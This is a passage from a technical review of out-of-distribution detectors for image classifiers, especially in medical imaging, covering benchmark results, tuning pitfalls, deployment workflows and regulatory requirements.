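The formal definition of a harmful shift does not settle this either. Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if classifiers that perform well on the old inputs disagree more on the new ones. They acknowledge that more kinds of shift count as harmful when the model is more complex. For a very flexible network, almost any recognisable change could count.

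*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on Detectron, citing its minimal tuning and its performance with fewer than 100 samples.

### Disagreement on ordinary inputs

A flexible network can also learn to disagree on ID inputs by memorising them one at a time. Ginsberg and colleagues trained copies to disagree on 100 images from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-10.1. Disagreement rose faster on CIFAR-10.1, and the gap peaked at about 50 training steps. After much longer training, the copies disagreed on nearly every image in both sets, so the test could no longer tell the sets apart.

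ERD has the same problem. Disagreement on ID images grew as training continued, and the right stopping time was harder to find with near-OOD images. When the known and unknown classes both came from CIFAR-10, accuracy on held-out ID images began to fall before the networks had learned the arbitrary label on all the unknown images. If training stops at that point, the networks still agree on some unknown images, but training longer causes false alarms on ID images.

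Both methods therefore assume that a network learns the pattern shared by a group of foreign inputs before it memorises individual ordinary ones. This assumption is plausible when many foreign inputs look alike, but a single foreign scan gives the network no shared pattern to learn.

Ginsberg and colleagues suggest training the copies until they disagree on about half of a fresh ID batch, which leaves room for more disagreement on a shifted batch. They also allow tuning the training procedure on the suspect batch, as long as the calibration runs then use the same settings. That seems unsafe, because settings chosen to produce a lot of disagreement on one batch make an alarm on that batch more likely. Choosing the settings on ID inputs avoids this problem.

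A model that is too simple can miss harmful shifts. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is curved but looks almost straight within the training data. Linear classifiers that fit the labels might then all agree on distant inputs and be wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues consider this limitation unavoidable, but they expect such a model to do poorly on ordinary test data too, so a hospital would be unlikely to deploy it.

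### Rejecting inputs or raising an alarm

Rejectron and ERD decide about individual inputs, while Detectron gives one answer for a batch. Detectron can therefore detect a shift that affects the whole batch but miss a single foreign input. Suppose its copies disagree on 20% of ordinary scans and 60% of foreign ones. An ordinary batch of 50 then has about 10 disagreements, with a standard deviation of about 3. One foreign scan raises the expected number only to 10.4, which is too small a change to detect, but a new scanner that affects the whole batch raises it to 30.

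A batch test can also detect a shift when no single input looks unusual, as on CIFAR-10.1. The test does not reliably identify which inputs to reject, although the disagreements give some indication. As Detectron removed images on which the copies disagreed, the classifier's accuracy on the rest rose.

Per-input methods need more unlabelled data than Detectron, which worked with 10 to 50 inputs. The smallest unlabelled sets in ERD's main image experiments had 1,000. With sets of that size, five-network ensembles had AUROCs of 87% for the CIFAR-10 split and 79% for CIFAR-100. Țifrea and colleagues suggest that a hospital retrain the ensemble each week on that week's scans. Doctors would review the scans it flags, and the ensemble would detect similar cases the following week.

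False alarms also accumulate when a batch test is repeated. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a weekly test raises two or three a year, and an hourly test raises more than 400. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would take at least 999 calibration runs, each training up to five copies of the classifier.

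## Studies of detectors on medical images

Most of the evidence so far comes from everyday photographs, where an OOD image usually shows a different object. In medical images the difference is often smaller. Someone may have drawn on the skin around a mole, a chest X-ray may show a pacemaker, or a new scanner may record the same tissue in slightly different colours.

### Ink marks and the invisible gorilla effect

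*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that, among marks that are hard to detect, most detectors do better on those that resemble the region the classifier relies on. This is an exception to researchers' usual assumption that OOD inputs become harder to detect as they come to resemble the training data. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

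The researchers trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors could separate 6,316 other clean photographs from photographs with ink or a colour chart. The average lesion is reddish brown, so they counted red ink as similar to it and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. They also used chest X-rays and photographs of pills and metal nuts, and ran 40 detectors in 3,795 settings altogether.

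The table gives AUROC in percent for the skin photographs, averaged over 25 ResNet-18 networks.

| Detector | Settings tried | Red ink | Other ink | Red, orange or yellow charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| ODIN | 15 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 59.7 | 57.0 |
| ViM | 12 | 75.3 | 74.5 | 65.2 | 64.0 |
| KNN | 330 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 66 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |

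Colour made little difference to MSP, but the Mahalanobis score did 13 points worse on the other inks than on red. Across ink and charts together, detectors that use hidden layers lost 7.1 points on average, and those that use the end of the network lost 1.5.

The better score depends on the artefact. With a threshold that rejects a fifth of clean photographs, MSP accepts about 52% of photographs with ink of any colour and about three quarters of those with colour charts. The Mahalanobis score accepts 54% of photographs with red ink and 64% of those with other ink colours, but only about 1% of those with colour charts.

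The red-ink figures come from only 22 photographs. The study's confidence intervals include variation between trained networks but not sampling error from the choice of photographs. That error is about six points for an AUROC of 77%, by a standard approximation, so the 13-point gap is much less certain than the published intervals indicate.

Two experiments on larger samples support the effect, though they suggest it is smaller. In the first, the researchers digitally recoloured the red, orange and yellow charts black, and the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. When they recoloured the other charts to match a lesion, it rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. The second experiment used 1,282 chest X-rays and a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, which appear bright. Small bright squares were about 6% easier to detect than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained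 the networks, dark squares were about 4% easier to detect than bright ones. This reversal is the best evidence that the classifier's task matters, because the squares were the same.

The proposed explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Colour differences between artefacts tended to lie along such directions (rank correlation 0.47), so even a large change of colour may add little to the distance.

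### The best layer for each kind of ink

The 66 settings for the Mahalanobis score are different places in the network to measure it. For each kind of artefact, the researchers kept the setting that did best on the same OOD images they used to report the result, so the 77.0% and the 63.6% may come from two different detectors.

Each number is an upper bound on what a single layer could achieve with these networks and images. On ink that is not red, the Mahalanobis score reaches 63.6% with the best layer, while MSP, which requires no such choice, reaches 68.7%. A better choice of layer would therefore not have made the Mahalanobis score match MSP there.

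The high values are much weaker evidence of how well a detector would work in a clinic. KNN's 85.7% on red ink is the best result from 330 settings on 22 photographs. The detectors were tuned and tested on the same images, which favours those with many settings over MSP. Even Lee and Kang's "within" protocol tested on images that had not been used for tuning.

Slightly varying the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images also changed the results. It lowered classification accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 85.6% on red ink and 70.9% on other ink, though the gap between the two remained. The AUROC of MSP rose to 71.8% on other ink but fell to 63.5% on red. Stronger variation lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

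The researchers narrowed the gap more by removing the five feature directions that responded most to colour. They found these directions on photographs with colour charts and tested their removal on photographs with ink. This is closer to a deployer's situation than tuning on ink itself, but it still requires a collection of artefacts labelled by colour.

### Pacemakers and the last layer

Implanted devices can affect clinical software as well as detectors. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes a program that detects bleeding on head scans less well in patients with implants such as shunts and pressure probes, mainly because metal distorts the image.

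Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested whether a detector would flag X-rays that show a pacemaker. They labelled by hand half of the frontal X-rays in CheXpert, a large public collection. They trained classifiers on X-rays without support devices to recognise fluid around the lungs, and used X-rays with pacemakers as OOD data. In a second test, they trained on men's X-rays and used women's as OOD data. The table gives AUROC in percent for ResNet-18, averaged over five splits of the data.

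| Score | Choice made on OOD data | Pacemaker | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | none | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Mahalanobis, equal sum over layers | none | 64.5 | 64.3 |
| Same sum without the last hidden layer | which layer to drop | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| ODIN | temperature and pixel shift | 66.1 | 60.4 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | layer, for each test | 75.1 | 72.2 |

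Detection using the last hidden layer, the usual choice, was barely better than guessing. Detection worked best at the 51st of the network's small processing steps for pacemakers, and at the 44th for patients of a sex not seen in training.

An equally weighted sum over every layer except the last recovers most of the difference on ResNet-18 and has no weights to fit. Its designers dropped the last layer after seeing OOD results, but this single choice helped on both tests and also on VGG16. On VGG16, the sum reached 67.4% for pacemakers, nine points below the best single layer.

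Fitting the weights to OOD data improved little on the equally weighted sum. A single detector used for both tests had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of ID and OOD images classified correctly) of 67.6% with equal weights and 68.1% with fitted ones. Four separate detectors at different depths reached 71.4%, but their thresholds were the best four found by searching on the same two tests. Anthony and Kamnitsas present the 71.4% as an upper bound.

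These results may explain why some earlier studies disagreed. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) cites one study in which the Mahalanobis score did much worse on chest X-rays than on natural photographs, and another in which a modified version did well. The modified version divides each layer's distance by the number of channels in that layer, so that deep layers don't dominate the total.

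### OpenMIBOOD

A broader comparison comes from Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, who tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks with 14 datasets in total. Each task has its own classifier and its own kinds of change:

- **Tissue slides.** The classifier finds dividing cells. The changes include a different slide scanner, other types of cancer and tissue from dogs.
- **Gallbladder surgery.** The classifier names the instrument in a video frame. The changes include smoke and unfamiliar instruments.
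- **Brain scans.** The classifier separates patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The changes include another scanner, another type of MRI image, strokes and tumours.

The table gives, in percent, the AUROC for two of these changes, then the average AUROC and FPR95 on near-OOD data over all three tasks.

| Detector | Constants | New slide scanner | Smoke | Near OOD, AUROC | Near OOD, FPR95 |
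|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | none | 54.2 | 32.0 | 48.7 | 92.4 |
| MSP | none | 53.4 | 32.0 | 53.2 | 91.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | none | 49.5 | 38.2 | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | none | 58.6 | 56.0 | 78.6 | 51.3 |
| ASH | percentile | 53.9 | 46.0 | 57.6 | 80.7 |
| KNN | number of neighbours | 58.0 | 34.1 | 71.6 | 62.6 |
| ViM | number of directions | 59.7 | 72.4 | 80.7 | 48.8 |
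| Mahalanobis, many layers | layer weights | 99.2 | 65.1 | 96.1 | 12.0 |

The ranking differs sharply from the one on ImageNet. The plain Mahalanobis score, which has no constant to tune, ranks fourth of 24, ahead of ASH and KNN, while MSP performs close to chance. Relative Mahalanobis fixed the plain score's weakness on natural images but does worse than the plain score here. Someone who picks a detector for medical images by its ImageNet results could therefore pick a poor one.

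MSP fails because the classifiers are often more confident on foreign images. When the network labelled a frame "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on ordinary surgery frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of the unfamiliar instruments in the pig operations mostly lay close to those of the grasper.

For the benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues set the constants of the tuned detectors on validation images from all the near OOD datasets, then tested on other images from the same datasets. ViM beat the plain Mahalanobis score by two points, which is not much more than the inflation Lee and Kang found when they tuned a single constant this way, so its lead may not hold on new data.

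The many-layer detector (the 2018 Mahalanobis detector) had the most help from OOD images, and Gutbrod and colleagues themselves call its result potentially misleading. It separated ordinary slides almost perfectly from a set that differed in species, cell type, scanner and hospital, but did much worse on slides from the same scanner and hospital that showed a different cell type. Early layers respond to simple features such as colour and edges, so the detector may be picking up where an image was made rather than what it shows.

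The brain scans raise the same doubt about the single-layer score. Its AUROC was 96.2% on the near OOD set, which contains diseases absent from training. It was 96.3% on scans that still showed only healthy people and Alzheimer's patients but differed in scanner or type of MRI image. A high AUROC on an unseen disease is weak evidence that the detector is detecting the disease if the images also come from a different source.

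Some image changes may not affect the classifier's prediction. In frames with moderate smoke, the smoke often covered areas without instruments. Flagging such a frame counts as a success in this benchmark, even if the classifier would have named the instrument correctly.

### Easier tests

Reports of near-perfect detection often involve images that are plainly unsuitable. In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), a detector judged 99 of 100 images correctly, but the 50 OOD images were photographs, X-rays and other images that were not brain scans. The paper lists harder tests, such as other types of scan and damaged MRI slices, as future work. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, report 97.5% accuracy at detecting side views sent to a system meant for frontal views.

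Clinical workflows do receive images of the wrong type, so a filter for them is useful. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of external photographs of the eye entering a workflow for retinal photographs, and notes that the two may be fairly easy to tell apart.

A simple confidence score can also do well on a suitable network. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, a score that averages the top class probability over the small tiles of a tissue slide reached an AUROC of 96.0% on the researchers' own OOD set, compared with 91.0% for a score based on the network's uncertainty estimate. The preprint computed each patient's score from the 200 tiles with the lowest values, so even this score depends on a constant.

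*Adaptive Gating and Focal Debiasing for robust few-shot retinal disease classification* uses a stricter protocol, in which the model and threshold were chosen on ID validation images and three outside collections of retinal photographs were used only for testing. A clinic could do something close to this itself.

### Failures of a liver model in use

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, asked whether a detector can find the scans on which a deployed model fails. The model outlines the liver on CT scans, and a failure is an outline that needs major correction. They tested six scores on scans from 400 patients in their own hospital's database and 100 patients from 69 outside sites in seven countries. Three readers judged the outlines and found 13 failures in the first group and 5 in the second.

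Bennett and colleagues set every threshold using scans from another 400 patients, which a radiologist had labelled as successes or failures. They used the same scans to choose the temperatures of two scores. The model consists of five networks, so they could also score how much the networks' outlines disagreed. The surface version of this disagreement score compares only the boundaries and counts points within 2 millimetres as agreeing.

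| Score | Constants besides the threshold | AUROC, internal / external | Failures caught, internal / external |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 64 / 60 | 54 / 40 |
| Temperature-scaled confidence | temperature, tuned | 56 / 47 | 15 / 20 |
| Energy | temperature, tuned | 55 / 37 | 31 / 0 |
| Disagreement in volume | none | 91 / 100 | 85 / 100 |
| Disagreement at the surface | 2 mm tolerance | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

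All values are percentages. Tuning a temperature on real failures did not improve on MSP, although there were so few failures that the differences could be due to chance. Disagreement between the networks worked far better and had no temperature to tune.

The perfect detection rate is less certain than implied by the paper's confidence interval of 100% to 100%. The paper computed that interval by resampling, which can only produce 100% when the score caught every failure in the original set. The binomial calculation used earlier for error rates shows that catching 13 out of 13 failures is compatible with a true rate as low as 79%. For the five external failures, the lower limit is 55%.

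The surface score also raised many false alarms. To catch the 13 internal failures, it flagged about 46 good outlines, so staff would have had to check about 59 scans. At the outside sites, it flagged about 22 good outlines along with the 5 failures.

The threshold depends on who defines a failure. One radiologist labelled the scans used for tuning, but a majority of three readers decided the test labels. That radiologist would have counted 10% of the internal test scans as failures, while the majority counted 3%. Bennett and colleagues add that each model update may require a new search for failures to reset the threshold, and that good models rarely fail.

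### Patient and workflow outcomes

None of these studies reports whether patients did better, whether doctors changed a decision after a warning, or how much time staff spent on false alarms. Bennett and colleagues used stored scans. Detectron's test on tissue from a new hospital measured only how often the detector raised an alarm.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that adding an AI reading to a live workflow increased the number of cancers found, but also raised staff workload by 6% and the callback rate for women by 11.3%. An OOD detector also adds reviews, and its AUROC does not show whether the detector prevents enough errors to justify that work.

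## What operation and regulation ask of a detector

Someone has to review every input the detector flags. Suppose a system receives 2,000 inputs a day and 1% of them are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs will wrongly flag 99 of the 1,980 ID inputs. If the detector also catches 60% of the OOD inputs, or 12 of 20, staff will review 111 inputs a day, of which about 11% are actually OOD. The system will answer the other eight OOD inputs as if they were ID.

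With a false-alarm rate $a$ and a share $c$ of outliers caught, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

Even if a detector caught all 20 OOD inputs at this false-alarm rate, only 17% of its alarms would be real, so lowering the false-alarm rate matters more than catching more OOD inputs. For half of the alarms to be real with 60% of OOD inputs caught, the rate would have to fall to about 0.6%, or 12 false alarms a day. Moving the threshold that far would also lower the share caught. If only 0.1% of inputs were OOD, about one alarm in 84 would be real at the original threshold.

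A better score therefore hardly changes the workload, but it lets fewer foreign inputs through. Raising the share caught from 60% to 75% catches three more a day and adds three reviews. A deployer considering tuning has to weigh such a gain against what tuning requires.

### What each constant costs

Tuning a constant can take hundreds of OOD examples. Suppose one setting catches 65% of outliers, another catches 60%, and the two disagree on 15%. With about 240 outliers, the five-point gap is twice its standard error. At 1% contamination, finding that many in a random sample means labelling about 24,000 inputs. The deployer also has to explain why future outliers should resemble these 240. Setting a threshold takes perhaps 1,000 ordinary inputs, which arrive in half a day, although someone still has to check them.

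Developers have to tune a detector's constants again whenever they update the classifier. Lee and Kang's best value for one constant differed tenfold between two versions of the same public network, so a developer can't assume that an old value still fits. A constant-free score also needs updating, because its threshold and any class averages depend on the network, but a script can recompute both from ID data.

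An assessor has to ask which data the developer used to tune a constant, how many values they tried, whether the same data reappear in the test results, and whether the value suits the current network. With a constant-free score, the assessor still has to check the formula, the layer, the preprocessing and the threshold.

These savings can be small. A developer who already has a good collection of outliers can rerun a hyperparameter search overnight, and the classifier itself involves far more choices than any detector.

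### The case for tuning on known hazards

Developers often know some of the out-of-distribution inputs their system will receive. The testing company UL Solutions gives an example in its account of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. If the training data lack a species of animal, the vehicle may misclassify that animal or fail to detect it, and could hit it. A developer who has found such a gap would find it hard to defend ignoring it just to keep the detector free of tuning. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving safety requirements from sources that include definitions of the input space, safety analyses and shortcomings that emerge in operation. All of these can reveal particular outliers.

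A fixed score can also work poorly for a particular hazard. On X-rays with pacemakers, the usual last-layer Mahalanobis score did little better than guessing, while the score from the best single layer reached an AUROC of 75%.

Whether tuning helps depends on what share of the foreign inputs are of the known kind. Suppose a fixed score catches 60% of every kind of foreign input, and a tuned score with the same false-alarm rate catches 90% of the known kind but only 50% of the rest. The tuned score catches more foreign inputs overall if the known kind makes up more than a quarter of them. If missing an input of the known kind is three times as serious as missing any other foreign input, the tuned score is better when that share is above a tenth.

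The developer could also keep the fixed score and add a separate check for the known hazard. Suppose the check catches 90% of known-hazard inputs with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the fixed score catches 57% of foreign inputs when its false-alarm rate is lowered from 5% to 4%. Together they raise false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary inputs. The table shows how many of the 20 daily foreign inputs each option finds, assuming the fixed score catches none of the known-hazard inputs that the check misses.

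| Detector | 10 known, 10 unexpected | 2 known, 18 unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Tuned score | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Fixed score and separate check | 14.7 | 12.1 |

These catch rates are invented, and a real check might use up more of the false-alarm allowance. Even so, a mistake in the check's constants, which come from the known hazard, can't change how the general score ranks everything else. Some checks don't need a neural network, for example when the file header already records that an X-ray shows a side view.

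Developers should test any detector they pick on each known hazard, even if its score has no constants to tune, and record the share of cases it detects. Switching to another score after a bad result is sensible, but the final test then needs examples that played no part in the switch.

### From calibration to routine use

Most deployers can start without any OOD examples and collect evidence as they go:

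1. **Calibrate on ID inputs.** Fix the classifier, the preprocessing and the score. Collect fresh ordinary inputs from the site where the system will run, have someone confirm that they are ordinary, and set the threshold for the chosen false-alarm rate.
2. **Run silently.** Score every incoming input for several weeks and log the score, the classifier's answer, the time, the device and the software version. Show no alarms to users, and let staff do the work as they did before, since nothing is rejecting inputs yet.
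3. **Review a sample.** Ask reviewers to label the inputs that would have raised an alarm, along with a random sample of those that would not. They should not see the scores, which could sway them.
4. **Recalibrate and switch on.** Reset the threshold on the inputs that reviewers confirmed as ordinary, and compare the expected number of alarms with the time that staff have.
5. **Repeat.** Keep reviewing a sample, and recalibrate on a schedule and after any change to the classifier, the sensors or the preprocessing.

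The silent period mainly reveals large changes. If the alarm rate jumps from 5% to 15% on the day a scanner is replaced, the deployer will see it in the log. A small share of outliers is harder to detect. In the running example, outliers raise the expected number of alarms in 30 days from 3,000 to about 3,300. But with 1,000 calibration inputs, the true false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 400 alarms over the same period. The deployer can't tell whether the extra 300 alarms come from outliers or from a threshold that is slightly too strict.

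Labels on the alarms settle that, but they don't cover the outliers the detector missed. In the example, eight of the 1,889 inputs accepted each day are outliers. Reviewers who label 100 accepted inputs a day will find about 13 outliers in a month, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The deployer can then estimate that the detector catches between 54% and 67% of outliers, a range of one standard error either side. The extra sample nearly doubles the daily reviews, from 111 to 211, so a deployer might use it for the first month and then shrink it.

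### What the reviewers' labels change

The deployer can use the labels to reset the threshold properly, as long as the ID inputs come from both sides of it. If the deployer recalibrates only on inputs that the detector accepted, each new threshold rejects more ID inputs. The first rejects 5% of them. A second, set to reject 5% of the remainder, rejects 9.75% of all ID inputs, and a third rejects 14.3%. To avoid this, the deployer should take a random sample of the whole stream or weight the reviewed inputs so that rejected inputs count in their true proportion.

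Setting the threshold on the whole unlabeled stream causes the opposite error. A threshold that flags the top 5% of all inputs raises 100 alarms a day. If nearly 12 of those are real, the false-alarm rate is about 4.5% instead of 5%, which is a small loss. But if 20% of the stream were OOD, the 100 alarms could catch at most a quarter of the 400 OOD inputs.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as ordinary. If class labels show that the classifier handles scans from a new machine correctly, the deployer can add those scans to the calibration set and stop flagging so many of them. A single threshold for both machines may then have to rise, which lets more real outliers through, so a separate threshold for each machine may work better. The deployer also needs class labels to bound the error rate on accepted inputs.

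After a month, reviewers in the example have confirmed about 360 foreign inputs among the alarms, more than the 240 needed to compare the two settings above. These real outliers from the right environment weaken the argument that nobody can tune without guessing, but they include only inputs that the current detector caught. If another setting would catch only six of the 12 that the detector finds each day but all eight that it misses, it would catch 14 of 20 foreign inputs instead of 12. On the confirmed alarms alone, it would appear to catch half as many as the current setting, so the deployer would reject it.

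Running several candidate scores silently and reviewing all their alarms reduces this bias. The deployer can tune on the earlier months and test on later ones, preferably leaving one kind of outlier out of tuning, as in whole-dataset hold-out. Until there are enough labels, a constant-free score is a reasonable choice for the live detector.

### Binding law and guidance

Regulators address the same problems through operating limits, monitoring and change control. None of the provisions below requires a detector without constants, and only some are binding.

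The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU product law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to keep it throughout their life, but it sets no number for "appropriate". Providers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page explains. For a system that abstains, an accuracy figure means little without the share of inputs it answers, so a careful provider would declare both.

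Article 8, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, also requires compliance to take account of the intended purpose and the acknowledged state of the art. A provider might therefore struggle to defend a constant-free score that is known to fail on its type of network, or a tuned score whose tuning data are unrelated to the intended use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices through binding rules and publishes guidance on how to meet them. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit for AI devices and how they should manage those devices afterwards. Manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. In July 2026 the FDA still listed the document as a draft that is not for implementation.

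The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out objectives for machine learning in aviation in its *Concept Paper*. The second issue covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, though binding rules may follow. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as listed in its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. The consultation ran for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and the agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

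*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it compulsory. ISO concedes in the introduction that AI applications vary too much for detailed requirements on the product or the development process. The specification instead offers principles that a manufacturer can use to build a safety argument for each project. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

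### Operating limits

EASA's objectives come closest to requiring an OOD detector. Under Objective EXP-05, applicants should design a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developer guarantees performance. The monitoring should cover the range and distribution of input parameters. Other objectives call for indicating the confidence in each output and monitoring whether outputs and confidence stay within specified limits.

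Range and distribution need different checks. A camera system that guides landings might allow approach angles between 2 and 4 degrees and any sun height above the horizon. If all training flights at a low sun used shallow approaches, a steep approach at sunset would pass both range checks even though the training data contained nothing like it. Only a check on the distribution could flag it.

The limits in a range check are constants, but they follow from the specification, so nobody has to tune them on outliers. The choice between tuned and constant-free detectors arises in the distribution check, for which EASA does not prescribe a method. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the aviation software company Daedalean, treats OOD detection as part of the safety assessment and discusses it again for a system that detects other aircraft by camera. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning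 Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the learned component. A developer therefore has to justify the detector, and an assessor has little to compare it with.

An operational design domain also differs from the training distribution. An input can be inside the domain and still be OOD, like the steep approach at sunset. An input can also look familiar when the aircraft is outside the domain, for example because it carries too much weight, which doesn't change the camera image. A detector that uses only images cannot enforce limits like this.

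In ISO/PAS 8800, the section on deriving safety requirements covers refining the definition of the input space and designing metrics and thresholds. ISO's August 2024 draft also had an annex with headings for OOD data and its mitigation, distributional shift, hyperparameter tuning, confidence calibration and monitoring of the environment. The annex is informative, which in ISO's usage means that it contains no requirements. It lists tuning among the safety measures for training, so it is not evidence that the specification favours detectors that need no tuning.

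The FDA's draft discusses input checks mainly as a defence against attacks. It recommends that manufacturers consider strict checks that inputs conform to expected patterns, to protect against inputs crafted to mislead the model. For poisoned data, it suggests anomaly detection and integrity checks. A distance score might help with either problem, but passing a test on unfamiliar photographs is no evidence that it would stop a deliberate attack.

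### Monitoring in use

The FDA says testing before release is not enough because patient populations, disease patterns and data pipelines change, and users of a highly automated device may not notice that it has become less accurate. It recommends that manufacturers plan how to detect changes in performance and their possible causes, including shifts in input data, changes in disease prevalence, and faults such as missing values or duplicate records. It also recommends that the plan describe how the manufacturer will deploy corrections and report the results to users.

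Whether a manufacturer must have such a plan depends on the route to market. The FDA generally doesn't require one for a 510(k), where the manufacturer shows that the device is equivalent to one already on sale. For a new type of device that goes through the De Novo route, the FDA may make monitoring a special control for every later device of that type. For premarket approval, the strictest route, it may make the plan a condition of approval. Whatever the route, the quality system rules (21 CFR Part 820) require manufacturers to manage risks from unwanted changes in performance, and 21 CFR Parts 803 and 806 require them to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

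The FDA also recognises that a factor which could change performance does not always threaten patients. A manufacturer can therefore use an alarm rate to decide where to look, but needs class labels to determine whether accuracy has fallen.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. Deployers may supply the data. A provider could meet part of this duty with logged scores and sampled reviews, but logged scores alone are weak evidence of performance, for the reason just given.

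EASA is more specific about what to record. Its anticipated means of compliance include recording enough data to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around it, and to follow trends over longer periods. One use it describes is checking whether inputs have drifted from the original assumptions about the domain. The log from the silent period already contains much of this data, provided the deployer keeps the inputs as well as the scores. Without the inputs, nobody can label a missed outlier afterwards or try another score on the same data.

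### Changes after approval

Recalibration changes how a device behaves, so a manufacturer has to know whether the change needs permission. In the United States, the FDA can authorise planned modifications in the original application through a predetermined change control plan, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The agency reissued its final guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

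A threshold set from ID data seems well suited to such a plan. The manufacturer could state the false-alarm rate, the number of ordinary inputs, the rule for choosing them, and how far it may move the threshold without seeking approval again. It could also promise to test each new threshold on a stored set of known hazards and to keep the old one if the share of hazards caught falls below a stated minimum.

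This does not exclude a tuned constant, but the manufacturer would have to specify more, such as the source of the outliers, the range of values to search, the criterion for choosing a value, and a test on outliers not used in the search. A plan that said only "we will retune the detector as needed" would give the reviewer nothing definite to assess. Some changes need no new submission even without a plan, and the FDA has separate guidance for deciding which changes need one.

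ISO/PAS 8800 lists retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment as responses to risks that appear in the field. It makes sense to follow the same order for a detector. If a developer retrains the classifier to recognise the missing animal, the class averages, the threshold and any tuned constants still describe the old network. Photographs of that animal are now ID, so they have to move from the outlier tests into the calibration set. Otherwise, the tests will count it as an error when the updated detector accepts them.
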